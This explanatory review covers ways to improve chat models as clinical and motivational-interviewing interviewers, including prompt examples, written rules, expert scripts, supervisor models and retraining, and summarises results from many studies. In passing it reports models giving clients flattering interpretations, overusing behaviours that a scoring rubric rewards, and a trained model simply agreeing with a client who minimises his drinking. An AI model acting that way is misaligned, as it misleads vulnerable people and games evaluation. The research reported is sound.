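Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of OpenAI's five new values is care, which includes following relevant professional norms. For a model acting as a psychiatrist, those norms would include asking a depressed patient about suicide. But the Model Spec describes a goal, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

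## Do examples in the prompt correct these failures?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add examples to its prompt. The examples that Chen and colleagues called crucial in 2023 were only lists of categories, such as "duration, causes". Later experiments have compared ways of using examples, which were usually much more detailed.

### How an example changes the reply

A chat model continues the text it has been given. If the system prompt contains only the instruction "show empathy", many replies would fit, and training has made "I'm sorry to hear that" a likely one. If the prompt also includes a sample exchange in which a patient says "I can't sleep" and the reply is "What happens when you go to bed?", the model is more likely to ask a short question about the patient's complaint.

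An example in the prompt may not influence every reply equally. Li and Campbell (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied how models work out a new task from instructions or examples. They found that a model represents what kind of task it faces throughout the text, but the representation it uses to carry out the task appears only at certain points.

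Some systems store many sample exchanges and retrieve those closest to the current conversation, rather than using the same few every time. They convert each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then pick the stored texts with the most similar numbers. Other systems have a model study the examples in advance and write down the strategy behind them, such as "when the client is hesitant, ask an open question". The prompt then contains the strategy instead of the examples.

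### One complaint, three prompts

Suppose a patient writes, "I've been feeling down." The prompts and replies below are invented illustrations and don't come from a real model.

| Prompt | What it says | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | "Act as a psychiatrist. Ask in-depth questions and show empathy." | "I'm sorry you're going through this. Have you noticed changes in your sleep, appetite or energy?" |
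| Listed kinds | The same, plus "Ask about things such as duration, causes and what the symptom is like. Show empathy, such as understanding." | "I understand how hard this is. How long has it lasted, what caused it, and what is it like?" |
| Two sample exchanges | The same as the instruction, plus two good replies. "I can't sleep" gets "What happens when you go to bed?" "I dread Mondays because of my boss" gets "Dreading every week sounds exhausting. What did he do this time?" | "What was yesterday like for you?" |

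The instruction gives the model a goal but doesn't specify how many questions to ask, what makes a question in-depth or what sort of sympathy to offer. The model can fill these gaps with its default style.

The listed kinds of follow-up question specify what to ask about but not how many questions to ask in one turn, so a model can ask about every item at once. "Understanding" is also still undefined, so a model can satisfy it by writing "I understand."

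The sample exchanges show replies that are short, ask one question, take up the patient's own words and express sympathy for something the patient said. But the model has to infer which of these features matter. Both replies address only what the patient has just raised, so a model that copied them might never ask about suicide unless the patient mentioned it. Two exchanges also can't show how to cover a dozen topics or when to stop.

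Developers still write prompts that list the kinds of question to ask. The history-taking prompt in *TrustMed-RL* (2026), a project on training models to diagnose, lists onset, duration, progression and character, among others. A separate rule requires the doctor model to ask about two to four closely related items at a time, so its questions are stacked by design.

A list of information to collect can also make a model worse at diagnosis. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) tested how well models question patients. Accuracy fell significantly when researchers told the models to collect demographics, symptoms, medical history and examination results before concluding. That list resembles the eight required topics in the 2023 prompt more than its kinds of follow-up question, so the result provides little evidence about whether naming a kind, such as "duration", helps.

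### Lists and examples in problem-solving therapy

*Toward Large Language Models as a Therapeutic Tool* (Filienko, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a prompt containing a list with one containing sample exchanges. GPT-4 delivered two steps of problem-solving therapy, a structured treatment, to people caring for a sick relative. It had to assess a symptom and then help set a goal.

All the prompts gave GPT-4 its role and told it to ask open-ended questions. Some added a numbered list of five things to find out: what the symptom was, how often it occurred, in what context, how severe it was and what the caregiver had already tried. Some added nine excerpts from sessions with a human therapist, six single exchanges and three longer ones. Some told the model to think step by step. Team members then chatted with each version while playing four invented caregivers, and five health professionals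 rated the conversations without knowing who or what had played the therapist.

| Prompt | Covered the five aspects (1–5) | Overall (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | 3.26 | 3.65 |
| Examples, step by step | 3.79 | 3.60 |
| List and examples | 4.70 | 3.75 |
| List and examples, step by step | 4.82 | 3.74 |
| List alone or examples alone | 4.60 | 4.35 |

The last row is ambiguous because the paper's methods section and results table conflict on which prompts were dropped. Before the rating, Filienko and colleagues dropped two prompts that had each produced at least one conversation with all five questions in a single turn. When the caregiver answered one question, GPT-4 repeated all five. One of the dropped prompts combined the list with step-by-step thinking. According to the methods section, the other used examples alone, but the results table includes a prompt with the same number and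 omits the prompt that used the list alone.

The scores suggest that the methods section is right. The only other prompt with examples and no list scored 3.79 for coverage, so the 4.60 more likely came from a prompt with a list. If so, nine excerpts from real therapy weren't enough to stop GPT-4 from stacking questions. The prompts that combined the list and the examples passed this check, though each was tested in only four conversations.

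Some results don't depend on the mix-up. Removing the list from the fullest prompt lowered the coverage score by about a point, so the examples alone couldn't fully replace the list. Whichever prompt the last row describes, it also did better overall than the combination. Empathy hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters gave every GPT-4 version, including the one that had only its role, between 1.60 and 1.80 for expressing warmth or concern.

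### Turning examples into written strategies

A model may do better with an explanation of an example than with the example itself. *Few-shot Dialogue Strategy Learning for Motivational Interviewing via Inductive Reasoning* (Xie, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a system called DIIR. Motivational interviewing helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking, and its practitioners try not to give unrequested advice.

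DIIR learns from transcripts of skilled counsellors:

1. A model reads a conversation up to the counsellor's next turn and writes its own reply.
2. Another model compares that reply with what the counsellor really said.
3. If they differ too much, a model writes an instruction that would bring the reply closer. The system tries again, up to three times.
4. The system stores the instruction with a short description of the situation, such as "the client is hesitant about change".

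In a new conversation, DIIR describes the situation, retrieves ten stored instructions for similar situations and has a model choose one to follow.

In one published case, a client had stopped smoking but still had cravings. The counsellor said, "It's something that's always on your mind." GPT-3.5 first called cravings normal and proposed discussing ways to manage them. It then wrote itself an instruction to acknowledge the struggle in one sentence and not jump to solutions. Its next reply began, "It sounds like it's been really tough for you". This was better listening, but it left out the counsellor's more precise observation that the craving never goes away.

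Xie and colleagues compared DIIR with four other prompts on late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives GPT-3.5 results first. Active listening is the share of behaviours that are questions or reflections. Reflections restate what the client said, either by simply repeating it (simple reflections) or by adding meaning (complex reflections). Non-authoritative behaviour excludes confronting, warning, directing, advising and giving information.

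| Prompt | Active listening (%) | Non-authoritative (%) | Complex reflections per simple one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 43.0 / 41.1 | 70.6 / 71.3 | 44.8 / 11.8 |
| Five random examples | 51.7 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 71.8 | 7.05 / 10.55 |
| Five retrieved examples | 54.3 / 45.8 | 82.8 / 71.8 | 4.28 / 4.18 |
| All example dialogues | 28.4 / 38.0 | 70.6 / 64.8 | 6.25 / 10.8 |
| DIIR | 61.1 / 59.6 | 95.1 / 94.4 | 115 / 135 |
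| Human counsellors | 59.0 | 81.7 | 2.3 |

Adding a few examples to the prompt improved active listening. When the system retrieved similar examples, the gain was about 11 points for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-4. Including all the example dialogues made both models perform worse than including none. DIIR did better than any of these prompts, even though it learned from only five dialogues.

Xie and colleagues count a higher ratio of complex to simple reflections (last column) as better, but the human counsellors used only 2.3 complex reflections for every simple one. Retrieved examples brought GPT-3.5 close to that ratio, while DIIR raised it to 115, so it almost never just repeated what the client had said. DIIR also informed and advised less than the counsellors did. It seems to have learned the rules of motivational interviewing and applied them more strictly than the people it learned from.

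The labels behind these figures are rough. A small classifier suggested five labels for each sentence and GPT-3.5 chose among them, because the classifier's first choice was right only about 60 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers which of two sets of replies better fitted a description of the style. With GPT-3.5, the workers clearly preferred DIIR to every way of using examples. With GPT-4, they slightly preferred the retrieved examples, but the difference wasn't significant. Written strategies may matter less for a model that makes better use of examples.

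### What happened in live conversations

In that experiment, the models continued transcripts of real conversations between people. In an actual interview, a model's own earlier replies affect how the conversation goes. In *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, Zeng and Nakano (2025) had 192 people talk to GPT-4o in one of four versions, about their diet or any change they wanted to make. Each person had to write at least 20 messages.

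One version had five sample dialogues of 15 utterances each in its prompt, and another was DIIR. In Zeng and Nakano's own system, GPT-4o keeps a structured record of the client's goals, problems, experiences and plans. Before writing the reply, it retrieves examples of counsellors' decisions, such as asking what effect an action had, and then makes its own decision. Human coders labelled every sentence.

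| Version | Questions (% of sentences) | Active listening (%) | Against the method's principles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample dialogues | 5.7 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| DIIR | 15.3 | 42.4 | 5.8 |
| Zeng and Nakano's system | 44.6 | 86.6 | 0.0 |
| Professional counsellors | not given | 64.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-4o mostly gave advice even with five sample dialogues in its prompt. Zeng and Nakano describe a loop in which users asked for suggestions and the model supplied them. Zeng and Nakano didn't test a version without examples, so the examples may have helped a little, but they didn't make GPT-4o a good interviewer.

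Examples seemed to work much better in the test by Xie and colleagues, where GPT-4 reached about 46 per cent active listening with retrieved examples. This may be because the counsellors' earlier turns in those conversations acted as extra examples. In the live conversations, GPT-4o was continuing from its own earlier advice, and 20 of its own replies could easily outweigh five sample dialogues. This is only a plausible explanation, because the coding also differed and real users pressed the model for advice.

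Examples can also show a model what to decide before it chooses its wording. Zeng and Nakano's system retrieves examples of decisions such as whether to ask a question and what to ask about. It listened more than the professionals did, possibly too much. Users also reported the most motivation after talking to the version with sample dialogues. Zeng and Nakano interpret this as over-reliance on AI, but their study lasted one session, so it can't establish who went on to change a habit.

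GPT-4o is the newest model in these therapy comparisons. A search found no 2025 or 2026 test that ran a current model as a clinician with and without sample exchanges and counted its questions, follow-ups or stock phrases.

### Do examples help a model hold back?

Premature closure needs a different kind of example, one where the right response is not to answer yet. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this with exam questions in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most important clue from each question, and they added an option to abstain. They gave models either no examples or the four training-set questions most similar to the one being asked. Abstaining was the correct answer to a quarter of the questions in the training set.

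The examples made a negligible difference on average, but individual results changed greatly in both directions. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of incomplete questions on which each abstained. The questions come from AMBOSS, a collection for medical training, and the prompt told the models to reason step by step.

| Model | No examples (%) | Four examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
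| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.7 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 26.9 |

Training moved the abstention rates of four of these Qwen models from between 8 and 66 per cent to between 27 and 30 per cent. The final rates are close to the share of abstentions in the training set, so the models may have copied how often the examples abstained without learning when to abstain. Qwen3-14B doesn't fit this pattern. In a sample that people checked, abstaining was appropriate for 38 of 49 incomplete questions (78 per cent), so a model that matched the training set's rate would still answer far too often.

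The zeros for the GPT models need checking because GPT-4o's scores without examples are identical for complete and incomplete questions, which suggests a mistake in the table or the scoring. The prompt also included the instruction to "select the correct answer", which may discourage abstaining.

An explicit instruction to abstain unless highly confident did more in the similar test by Handler and colleagues. The two tests used different models and questions, but a developer who wants a model to hold back should probably tell it so as well as give examples. For an interview, the examples would also need to show the model asking for the missing fact.

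### How examples go wrong

A model can copy the content of an example along with its form. *PsychBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) tested 16 models on 300 real psychiatric cases. Adding a single example to the prompt made the models' summaries of patient records much closer to the expected format and professional wording. But the models became slightly less accurate at identifying which other illnesses a doctor should rule out. The researchers suspect that the example biased the models' choices. For instance, if the example compares depression with schizophrenia, a model may suggest schizophrenia again for a patient whose correct alternative diagnosis is bipolar disorder.

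Examples can also replace one template with another. Both replies in the invented prompt above end with a question that begins "What", so a model could start asking every patient what happened next. One of DIIR's published strategies has the therapist reflect the client's feelings in one sentence and ask a question in the next. That suits many moments, but a patient will notice the pattern if it is repeated 20 times.

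Retrieval is meant to find examples that fit the patient, but it can only match what the system's description of the patient includes. In another case from Xie and colleagues, a therapist has just listed the health risks of heavy drinking, and the client says, "Well, that's not good news." DIIR describes the client as hesitant and retrieves a strategy for hesitant people, which begins with advice about risks and benefits. GPT-3.5 then tells the client that "it's important to consider the potential risks and benefits", although the client has just reacted to hearing the risks. Asking which risks worried the client would have fitted better.

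The examples may also come from the wrong point in a conversation. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an older Gemini model kept its English at a requested difficulty, on a six-level scale from beginner to advanced. Without examples, the model typically missed the target by about 1.3 levels. Eight sample conversations reduced the error to 0.8, and a hundred did no better. This is clear evidence that sample conversations can control how a model talks. But when all the samples were the same length, they worked well only if the current conversation was that long too. Two brief sample exchanges may therefore guide a model's first reply to a patient better than its fifteenth.

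Retcon labels every earlier turn, including those in the current conversation, with its measured difficulty, so the earlier turns become examples of what each label means. This reduced the error to 0.9 levels with no sample conversations and to 0.7 with four. A clinical version could label a doctor's earlier turn "three questions" and then request "one question". But Kogan and colleagues tested only language difficulty, and they warn that something like emotion would be harder to measure during a conversation.

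Finally, a prompt's influence can fade as a conversation goes on. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which models played students with ADHD. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem also affects models newer than the 2023 ChatGPT. Each conversation had 28 turns, and model judges scored the student's symptoms after every four turns. Compared with doing nothing, repeating the whole description of the student reduced drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22 to 27 per cent.

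A more specific correction reduced drift by 87 per cent. To produce it, a separate model compared the latest turns with the student's earlier behaviour and wrote a short instruction about what had changed. Part of the advantage comes from the study's design, because this model received scores for the same 18 symptoms used to measure drift. The study is also only indirect evidence about sample exchanges, because the student prompts described behaviour rather than demonstrating it. Still, there is no obvious reason why an example at the start of a long conversation would keep its influence better than a description.

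Fading also depends on the model and the task. In a published run from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 followed its instructions for four turns. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B began exceeding its word limit on the second turn and recovered after a reminder.

### Do examples supply understanding?

Chen and colleagues thought that examples improved ChatGPT's understanding of clinical skills. Alternatively, the model may already have these skills, and the examples only lead it to use them.

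Some invented numbers show how selection could work. Suppose a prompt that says only "act as a psychiatrist" makes the default style 95 per cent likely and a good interviewer's style 5 per cent likely, and that a sample exchange is ten times as likely to appear in a good interviewer's transcript as in a default one. One such exchange changes the odds of the good style from 5:95 to 50:95, which makes it 34 per cent likely. A second raises that to 84 per cent and a third to 98. The examples only indicate which kind of transcript the model is continuing, without teaching it anything about interviewing. Further examples would soon stop helping, much as they did for Kogan and colleagues.

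Real models don't necessarily make this calculation. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains why the question interests theorists. A model trained on a limited set of tasks best fits its training data by treating any new examples as pointing to one of those tasks, which would seem to leave it no way to work out a task it has never seen. Researchers call identifying a familiar task "task recognition" and working out a new one "task learning", the terms in the title of *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025).

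Most of the evidence suggests that examples select an ability the model already has. In Qi's counselling test, an instruction without a sample exchange was usually enough to make GPT-5.4 give minimal responses. In the smoking case, the counsellor's reply showed GPT-3.5 what the method calls for, but the model could already put the idea into words and act on it, since it wrote the strategy it then followed. Xie and colleagues also found that randomly chosen examples improved active listening almost as much as examples retrieved to match the client. If the models had been learning how to answer a particular kind of client, the matched examples should have had a larger advantage.

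Examples also do little to help a model recognise empathy. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) compared prompts for a model that judges whether a chatbot's replies are empathetic. Its judgments correlated with the reference scores at 0.28 when the prompt had neither examples nor guidance, and at 0.31 with examples. The correlation was 0.33 when the prompt listed signs of empathetic behaviour to look for, and 0.37 when it combined those signs with examples chosen for each case. All of these correlations are weak, so the model may well have lacked some understanding that a few examples did little to supply.

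Examples can still give a model information it could not otherwise know, such as how a particular hospital writes its records. That may be why a single example improved the format so much in PsychBench. *CL-bench* (2026) separates this kind of learning from following a pattern by requiring models to learn new knowledge from the prompt, such as a fictional legal system, and use it to solve problems. In February 2026, the best model solved only 23.7 per cent of the tasks. Most of what a psychiatrist needs to ask a depressed patient is in published textbooks, so a clinical prompt rarely has to contain knowledge that new to the model.

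Selection explains judgment less convincingly, such as recognising that "tired of everything" needs a question before the interview moves on. A test could keep the sample replies but shuffle them among the patients, so that "I dread Mondays because of my boss" gets "What happens when you go to bed?" If the model's follow-up questions stayed just as relevant, the examples would only be setting a style. If the questions became less relevant, the model must have been learning from how each reply fitted what the patient had said.

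## What other corrections work, and what do they cost?

A model given sample exchanges has to infer the rules behind them. A developer can instead write out the rules, have a second model check each reply, or retrain the model, though retraining usually costs more. Most tests of these methods involve motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor doesn't need to reach a diagnosis.

### Detailed written instructions

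For *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) wrote a long prompt that explains the theory of motivational interviewing and defines skills such as reflections and open questions, but contains no sample exchanges. The prompt is meant to make the model listen instead of advising, and includes an instruction not to repeat content or style.

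The team tested ten models on 96 transcripts written for the test, then tested the best three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3 27B, on 34 real sessions from an addiction clinic in India. At each turn, the model saw the real conversation so far and wrote the therapist's next line. Raters scored the results without knowing who wrote them, using the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), a standard measure of how well a session follows motivational interviewing.

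All three models showed good competence on the real sessions, and Gemini ranked first on 26 of the 34, compared with 7 for the psychiatrist who had conducted them. But the models overused the behaviours that score well under the MITI code. About 96 per cent of their reflections were complex, meaning they added meaning to what the patient had said, compared with 39 per cent of the psychiatrist's. Their typical reply was 27 to 46 words long, while hers was 7. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" may be the more helpful response but gets no credit under MITI.

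One client, whose father drank heavily, said he hadn't smoked or drunk until he graduated because he was more into sports. The psychiatrist said, "Okay." Gemini called his abstinence "a very conscious choice to go in a completely different direction" from his father. The client hadn't said that, and a client who is asked to confirm a flattering interpretation may simply agree.

In the published excerpts, most of Gemma's and Grok's replies also begin with "It sounds like", despite the instruction not to be repetitive. The test made this instruction almost impossible to follow, because the models' input never included their own earlier replies.

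It's unclear how much the long prompt helped, because Jha and colleagues didn't test a simple one. In an earlier study they cite, GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5 on MITI's two overall ratings, while the models in the new study scored above 4. But GPT-4o had to hold 45-minute conversations with actors, which is harder than writing one line at a time.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, compared two prompts for GPT-4. They trained a classifier to predict whether users would consider a reply high quality, then based the second prompt on what the classifier favoured. The second prompt raised the share of replies predicted to be high quality from 38 to 47 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for human therapists. GPT-4 gave less unrequested advice, but it used more directive wording and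 gave more warnings and unrequested expressions of concern.

Some of the improvement may come from changes in punctuation rather than better counselling. The classifier counted punctuation as well as words, and the new instructions included one to avoid overusing apostrophes. Apostrophe use fell by 0.73 standard deviations, while unrequested advice fell by only 0.26.

Written rules can also target premature closure. The prompt in *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a system for taking medical histories, requires at least 5 questions, allows up to 60, and permits only those that could affect the diagnosis. The minimum is low, since the first ChatGPT doctor of 2023 could have met it in one turn by asking five questions at once. The prompt also bans questions that partially overlap with earlier ones, so a model that has asked about a patient's sleep might not follow up by asking what is wrong with it.

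*TrustMed-RL* has a more useful rule, which is to treat "I don't know" as unknown rather than as "no". But its prompt then forbids asking about that topic again, although a guarded patient may answer the second time.

### Telling the model which tactics it has used

A system can track the model's earlier tactics and list them in the prompt. Zhan and colleagues tried this with two small Qwen3 models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters). One prompt defined the ten tactics and asked for variety. Another also listed the tactics used in each earlier turn and told the model to prioritise those it hadn't used.

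With the list of past tactics, stickiness (the chance that a tactic returns in the next turn) fell from 0.51 to 0.40 in the smaller model and from 0.57 to 0.40 in the larger. The definitions alone reduced it by only 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.05 in the larger. The empathy score given by a model judge, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.60 to 3.89 for the smaller model but hardly changed for the larger (3.75 to 3.78).

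The larger model also talked about itself more. Its score for this rose from 1.08 to 1.48 out of 5, probably because self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics, so a model told to try something new will eventually use it. Removing self-disclosure from the list might solve this.

Another method made the model write several candidate replies and choose among them. It reduced stickiness about as much when combined with the basic prompt, but empathy fell to 3.22 and 3.51.

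### Scripts written by experts

If a model wanders or leaves out important questions, experts can write the questions in advance. For *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) had 15 people with degrees in clinical or health psychology write branching scripts to help people become more physically active. The scripts covered 26 topics in 1,876 lines of dialogue.

In an online study, 43 people talked to four chatbots. One recited the script, and the other three ran on GPT-4o. Of those three, one was given only a role and a topic, one was fine-tuned on the scripts, and one was given the script's possible next lines in its prompt at every turn.

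| Chatbot | Expert questions asked (%) | Empathy (1–5) | Motivation to change (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script only | 98.8 | 2.53 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o, role and topic | 12.6 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on scripts | 70.2 | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, script in prompt | 96.4 | 3.07 | 3.42 |

The 12.6 per cent is weaker evidence against that version than it seems, because that version had never seen the experts' questions and may have asked good ones of its own. The ratings are better evidence. People rated GPT-4o with the script in its prompt as more motivating and more engaging than the fine-tuned version.

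Writing whole scripts takes a lot of work, so Sun and colleagues developed a version that takes less. GPT-4o first chooses whether to ask a question, reflect what the person said or give advice. For questions and advice, it retrieves a line written by an expert and rephrases it to fit the conversation. It writes reflections without a script. This version needs 704 expert lines instead of 1,876 (37.5 per cent as many), though the team didn't measure how much time it saved.

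They tested this version in a 10-day field study with 21 people. Everyone used the script-only chatbot for five days, and either the full-script or the reduced-script GPT-4o for the other five. The two GPT-4o versions had similar ratings, including 3.54 and 3.70 for empathy, and none of the differences was significant. But a different group of only about ten people used each one, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

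The model's choice between asking, reflecting and advising is also unreliable. In recorded counselling sessions, GPT-4 chose the same strategy as the human counsellor 50 per cent of the time in one dataset and 34 per cent in another. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because several strategies can suit the same moment. That is often true, but not when someone hints at suicide.

In a clinical interview, giving the model a list of expert questions would make it much more likely to ask about suicide and past elation. The list would help less with follow-up questions. If a patient says "I just get tired of everything sometimes", the best question is about those words, and no expert can have written it in advance. The model would therefore need to write some of its own questions.

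### A second model that checks each reply

*PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model to supervise the one that talks to the client. The supervisor scores each draft against MITI, using the last four turns as context. If the draft falls below a threshold, the supervisor explains what is wrong and the first model rewrites it once. The team set the thresholds halfway between the average scores of good and bad human counselling sessions.

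The tests covered five models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations with simulated clients. A supervisor told only to look for safety, helpfulness and empathy requested changes to 0.39 per cent of replies and made almost no difference. The MITI supervisor requested changes to 32.67 per cent. As with in-depth questions, a general request for good replies seems to achieve little unless it specifies what a good reply is.

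The table shows the results for GPT-6 Sol. Partnership, which MITI rates from 1 to 5, means treating the client as an equal.

| | No supervisor | MITI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 4.55 | 4.97 |
| Empathy | 4.63 | 4.90 |
| Complex reflections per turn | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Questions per turn | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Attempts to persuade per turn | 0.004 | 0.005 |

GPT-6 Sol hardly ever tried to persuade the client, even without a supervisor. This suggests that a recent model can avoid persuading clients when its prompt includes the principles of motivational interviewing, although it may try to persuade real clients more often than simulated ones.

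The gains in the table are partly circular, because the same model generated the revision requests and scored the finished conversations. Kim and colleagues therefore had 60 mental health professionals rate replies before and after revision. Their ratings rose from 4.09 to 4.37 for empathy and from 4.03 to 4.43 for safety. A clinician on the team also compared 48 pairs and judged 30 of the revised replies better, 8 about the same and 10 worse.

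In some of the replies that got worse, the revision had replaced an open question with a supportive statement. Questions per turn also fell by half. This counts as progress under MITI, because motivational interviewing favours reflections over questions, but in a psychiatric interview the doctor would learn less. The team didn't test a supervisor with a different checklist, which might have the opposite effect, for example by sending back any reply that ignores a worrying answer.

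The method also costs more to run. Every reply needs a draft and a check, so the patient waits for at least two model calls instead of one, and about a third of replies also need a rewrite.

### Training for variety

Retraining changes a model's weights, so the correction doesn't depend on a prompt. Zhan and colleagues call their retraining method MINT, for Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training. It is unrelated to the diagnostic benchmark of the same name.

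For each conversation, the model writes eight possible next replies. The system scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score measures quality, using a reward model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies. The rest measures novelty, which is how much the reply's mix of tactics differs from the previous turn's.

To compute the novelty score, the system first adds 0.1 to every tactic's count so that no share is zero. It then calculates Q × ln(Q ÷ P) for each of the ten tactics and adds up the results. P is the tactic's share of the previous turn, and Q is its share of the new reply.

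| New reply | Novelty |
|---|---|
| Validation and advice | 0 |
| Validation and a question | 0.80 |
| Paraphrasing and a question | 1.60 |

The system rescales quality and novelty from 0 to 1 within the group of eight and adds them. An odd but novel reply can therefore score lower than a more conventional one of higher quality.

The next table compares this with training on quality alone. Each pair of figures gives the smaller model first.

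| | Words per reply | Empathy (1–5) | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 70 / 75 | 3.60 / 3.75 | 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Prompt with past tactics | 66 / 73 | 3.89 / 3.78 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Quality-only training | 199 / 205 | 4.42 / 4.62 | 0.65 / 0.67 |
| MINT | 171 / 170 | 4.54 / 4.67 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
| Human supporters | 21 | 2.90 | 0.27 |

Training on quality alone made the models more repetitive, probably because it taught them to put more into each reply. They used about 6.5 of the ten tactics per turn, enough to produce a stickiness of about 0.65 by chance. MINT avoided this increase, but it reduced stickiness below the starting level only in the larger model. The prompt with past tactics led to slightly lower stickiness than MINT in both models, without any training.

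MINT's advantage is that its replies encourage the person to say more. The judge's score for this rose from about 1.6 to 4.9 out of 5, and the score for unrequested advice fell by 40 to 45 per cent. Quality-only training improved overall empathy nearly as much as MINT did, so most of that gain came from the quality reward.

The drawback is that replies more than doubled in length, to about 170 words. The judge may have encouraged this, since it gave the human supporters' short replies the lowest empathy score in the table. Zhan and colleagues also tried rewarding variety within a single reply. The models then used almost nine tactics per reply, referred to themselves far more and reached a stickiness of 0.86.

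Novelty is also an imperfect goal for an interview. MINT compares each turn only with the previous one, so a model could alternate between two formulas and still get the full novelty reward. Stickiness wouldn't detect this either. A patient who mentions suicide may also need several questions in a row, which the reward discourages. The team tested MINT only on fixed transcripts, so it's unknown how the trained models would behave over a whole conversation of their own.

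### Training a model to take a history

MINT doesn't teach a model which facts to look for. *Note2Chat* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B this skill using hospital notes, which are much easier to obtain than recorded interviews. The notes covered ten conditions, including heart failure, pneumonia and skin infections.

1. GPT-4o turned the notes of 4,472 patients into invented conversations between a doctor and a patient, and Qwen learned to imitate the doctor.
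2. Qwen then interviewed simulated patients. The team kept the interviews that reached the right diagnosis and uncovered the most facts, and trained it on those too.
3. Finally, preference training taught it to favour better interviews over worse ones.

The team did the last step in two ways, training one version on comparisons of whole interviews and the other on comparisons of single turns. Whole interviews gained points for facts and a correct diagnosis and lost points for every turn. In the single-turn version, a question scored 1 if it brought out a new relevant fact and 0 otherwise, while a correct diagnosis scored at most the share of facts found so far.

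The turn-by-turn scoring discourages the model from diagnosing too early. If the model has found 40 per cent of the facts, a correct diagnosis earns at most 0.4, so asking another question is worth more than diagnosing if it has a better than 40 per cent chance of revealing something. Once the model has found 80 per cent of the facts, that chance must be better than 80 per cent.

| Model | Facts brought out (%) | Correct first diagnosis (%) | Turns |
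|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 15.7 | 38.8 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2 | 49.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.5 | 51.4 | 31.9 |
| Trained on whole interviews | 55.4 | 62.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained turn by turn | 46.2 | 70.0 | 17.3 |

The gains over the untrained model are large, and the turn-by-turn version needed fewer questions than GPT-4o. The version trained on whole interviews found more facts but took ten more turns and was less accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o and Gemini, because the 500 test patients had the same ten conditions and the same source of notes as the training patients. On 20 cases, also with simulated patients, the trained model did about as well as one practising clinician.

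Neither scoring method discourages asking several questions in one turn. The whole-interview version applies its penalty to turns, so three questions in one turn receive the same penalty as one. In the turn-by-turn version, asking three questions gives three chances to reveal the new fact that earns the point. In a published interview, one turn from the whole-interview version covers fever, chills, nausea, vomiting and difficulty breathing. Both versions start that interview with "I'm sorry you're feeling this way".

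Later work is meant to credit individual questions more precisely. *PCQC* (2026) uses patient facts that never came up in the conversation to work out what the unasked questions would have revealed. The model can then learn that a question was poor because a better one was available, even if the interview ended with the right diagnosis.

### When training against one fault creates another

When a client says "I don't drink that much", a counsellor who argues may make him defensive, while one who agrees lets the subject drop. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested what happens when preference training penalises only the arguing. It used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Between 24 and 60 per cent of their replies to such clients argued or lectured, while less than 10 per cent gave in.

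A model judge then compared each new reply with the original model's on persistence (keeping the conversation on the change the client came to discuss) and attunement (respecting the client's position and right to choose). The table shows, for Qwen3-8B, how often the judge preferred the new reply. If nothing had changed, both figures would be about 50 per cent.

| Change to the model | Persistence (%) | Attunement (%) |
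|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 45 | 81 |
| Training on good replies only | 35 | 52 |
| Preference training against arguing | 40 | 61 |
| Preference training against both faults | 42 | 58 |

Preference training against arguing improved attunement in only two of the three models and reduced persistence in all three. Persistence probably fell because argumentative replies also keep the conversation on the subject, and the training made those replies rarer. A written instruction improved attunement much more, and its effect on persistence was too small to distinguish from chance.

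In one example, a client says he has five or six beers spread over an evening. The original model says this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about that. The trained model replies, "That's a good point", and agrees that what matters is how he drinks rather than how much. A psychiatrist would make a similar mistake by accepting "not really" as an answer to a question about suicide because the patient seems uncomfortable.

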